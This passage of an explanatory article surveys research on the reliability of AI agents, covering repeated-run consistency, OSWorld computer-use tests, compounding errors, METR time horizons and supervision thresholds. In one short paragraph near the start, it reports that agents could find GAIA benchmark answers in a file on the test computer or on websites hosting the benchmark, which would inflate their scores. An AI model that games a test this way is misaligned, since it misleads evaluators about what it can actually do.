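The study covers two benchmarks and uses one version of the surrounding agent software for each. Different software could produce different results. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in a product that samples. Reasoning models ran at their default settings, so this doesn't affect all the models equally.

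Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looked up the answers would appear both accurate and consistent. The researchers corrected this problem.

Rabanser and colleagues reply to two objections. One is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so reliability need not be measured separately. They agree that a perfect model would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from perfect and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. Agents A and B are an example. The objection is stronger at higher accuracy. If agent B's success rate were 95% instead of 80%, its pass^5 would be 77%, and at 99% it would be 95%.

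The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable, as with the three drafts of a poem. The researchers reply that users can change the weight of each measure or leave it out. This is sensible, but it makes the overall ranking less meaningful, because firms with different needs could rank the same agents differently.

### Agents that operate a computer

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of inconsistency in agents that click, type and open programs on a desktop computer. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary software such as spreadsheets and web browsers.

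An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and about 22% in none. The researchers tested whether the inconsistency came from randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, or changes of plan between runs.

#### Randomness

Researchers ran three open models with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. The models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, probably because the computer behaved differently between runs. For example, a window might open slightly later and produce a different screenshot.

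Other tests support this. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's results also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

#### Ambiguous instructions

In one task, the agent had to use Google Scholar to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table. The marking program accepted only an exact match, but the instruction didn't specify which figures to copy from his page. The researchers rewrote such instructions to include what the program checked. In other tests, they let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user who could see what was wrong.

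| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Original, with unexplained retries | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Original, with retries and feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clarified, with plans from earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |

Clarifying the instructions helped GPT-5 most. The marking program had presumably counted some of GPT-5's reasonable readings of a vague request as failures. Feedback helped all three models, but somebody had to notice and explain each failure, so these results are closer to supervised than unattended use.

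A higher average success rate also makes an agent more likely to solve a task in all three runs, even if it becomes no more consistent. Dividing the share of tasks solved in all three runs by the average success rate gives the chance that a successful run would be followed by two more successes on the same task. Clearer instructions raised this chance from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 but left it at about 70% for Kimi, which solved more tasks without becoming more consistent.

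#### Changes of plan

For the last row of the table, a language model compared several runs of the same task, listed what worked and what failed, and wrote a plan for the next runs. GPT-5's results improved from 58% to 65% after two rounds. Claude's fell from 67% to 63% after the first round, then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects the comparison software couldn't easily detect.

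This method suits tasks that people repeat, such as a weekly report. It also needs a record of which runs succeeded, and the researchers supplied the correct results. Plans that the agent wrote before attempting the task were less useful. In the earlier test with open models, reusing one such plan on every run gave OpenCUA only a small gain over ordinary sampling and the other two models little or none.

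Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents repeatedly, letting them ask about unclear instructions, and favouring plans that have worked consistently. Their results give little support to the idea that removing randomness is enough to make an agent succeed every time.

### Errors over many steps

People sometimes argue that agents can't complete long tasks because small errors compound. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing it is $p^n$.

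| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is right, and it shows why a 1% error rate that hardly matters in a short conversation can be serious in a long task. But it relies on two assumptions that are often false.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step wrong in one task out of 100 and every step right in the other 99. It would still get 99% of steps right, but it would finish 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Real agents fall between these two cases, because their errors tend to concentrate in the tasks that are hard for them.

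The formula also assumes that no error can be corrected. A coding agent that makes a typing mistake usually gets an error message and can fix it. If an agent with a 1% error rate corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. Recovery is harder when the agent has already sent a payment, or when it doesn't notice the mistake and builds on it, as models often did with their early answers in long conversations.

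The evidence suggests that recovering from mistakes matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. How quickly errors build up over hours or days of work is still an open question, which Rabanser and colleagues list for future research. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about steps that nobody can undo, but it does not predict well how long an agent can work.

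### Time horizons

One way to measure how reliably agents succeed is to give them tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers run each model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, reports the human times at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

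The 80% horizon is shorter because a model succeeds more often on easier tasks. If errors did compound at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and 13 minutes, and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. These figures are only an illustration, since the curve fitted to real results can have a different slope, but they show why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that must almost always succeed.

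In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

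A time horizon also can't distinguish agent A from agent B. A model that succeeds every time on half of all four-hour tasks and never on the other half has the same 50% horizon as a model with an even chance on each task. Similarly, an 80% horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model will complete a particular four-hour task in four runs out of five.

### Working without supervision

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more independently an agent works, the more reliable it has to be. A programmer who reads a coding assistant's suggestions can reject the bad ones, but when an agent issues refunds on its own, its mistakes reach customers. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

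One proposal is that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, as aviation authorities do before an aircraft enters service. The aviation target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Most office work doesn't need such a strict limit, but a firm still has to decide what failure rate it can accept for each task.

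As with the invoice programs, the firm could give a person the two tasks that agent A can't do, but it would have to check every run of agent B. If the check is accurate and the agent's actions are reversible, the firm could let agent B try again after a failure. Agent B would succeed within two attempts 96% of the time and within three 99.2% of the time.

A firm needs more runs than most studies use to find out which kind of agent it has. An agent with a 55% chance of completing a task will succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. By the earlier calculation for records with no failures, the firm would need about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. It would need that many runs for each type of task, and would have to repeat at least some of them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools changed.
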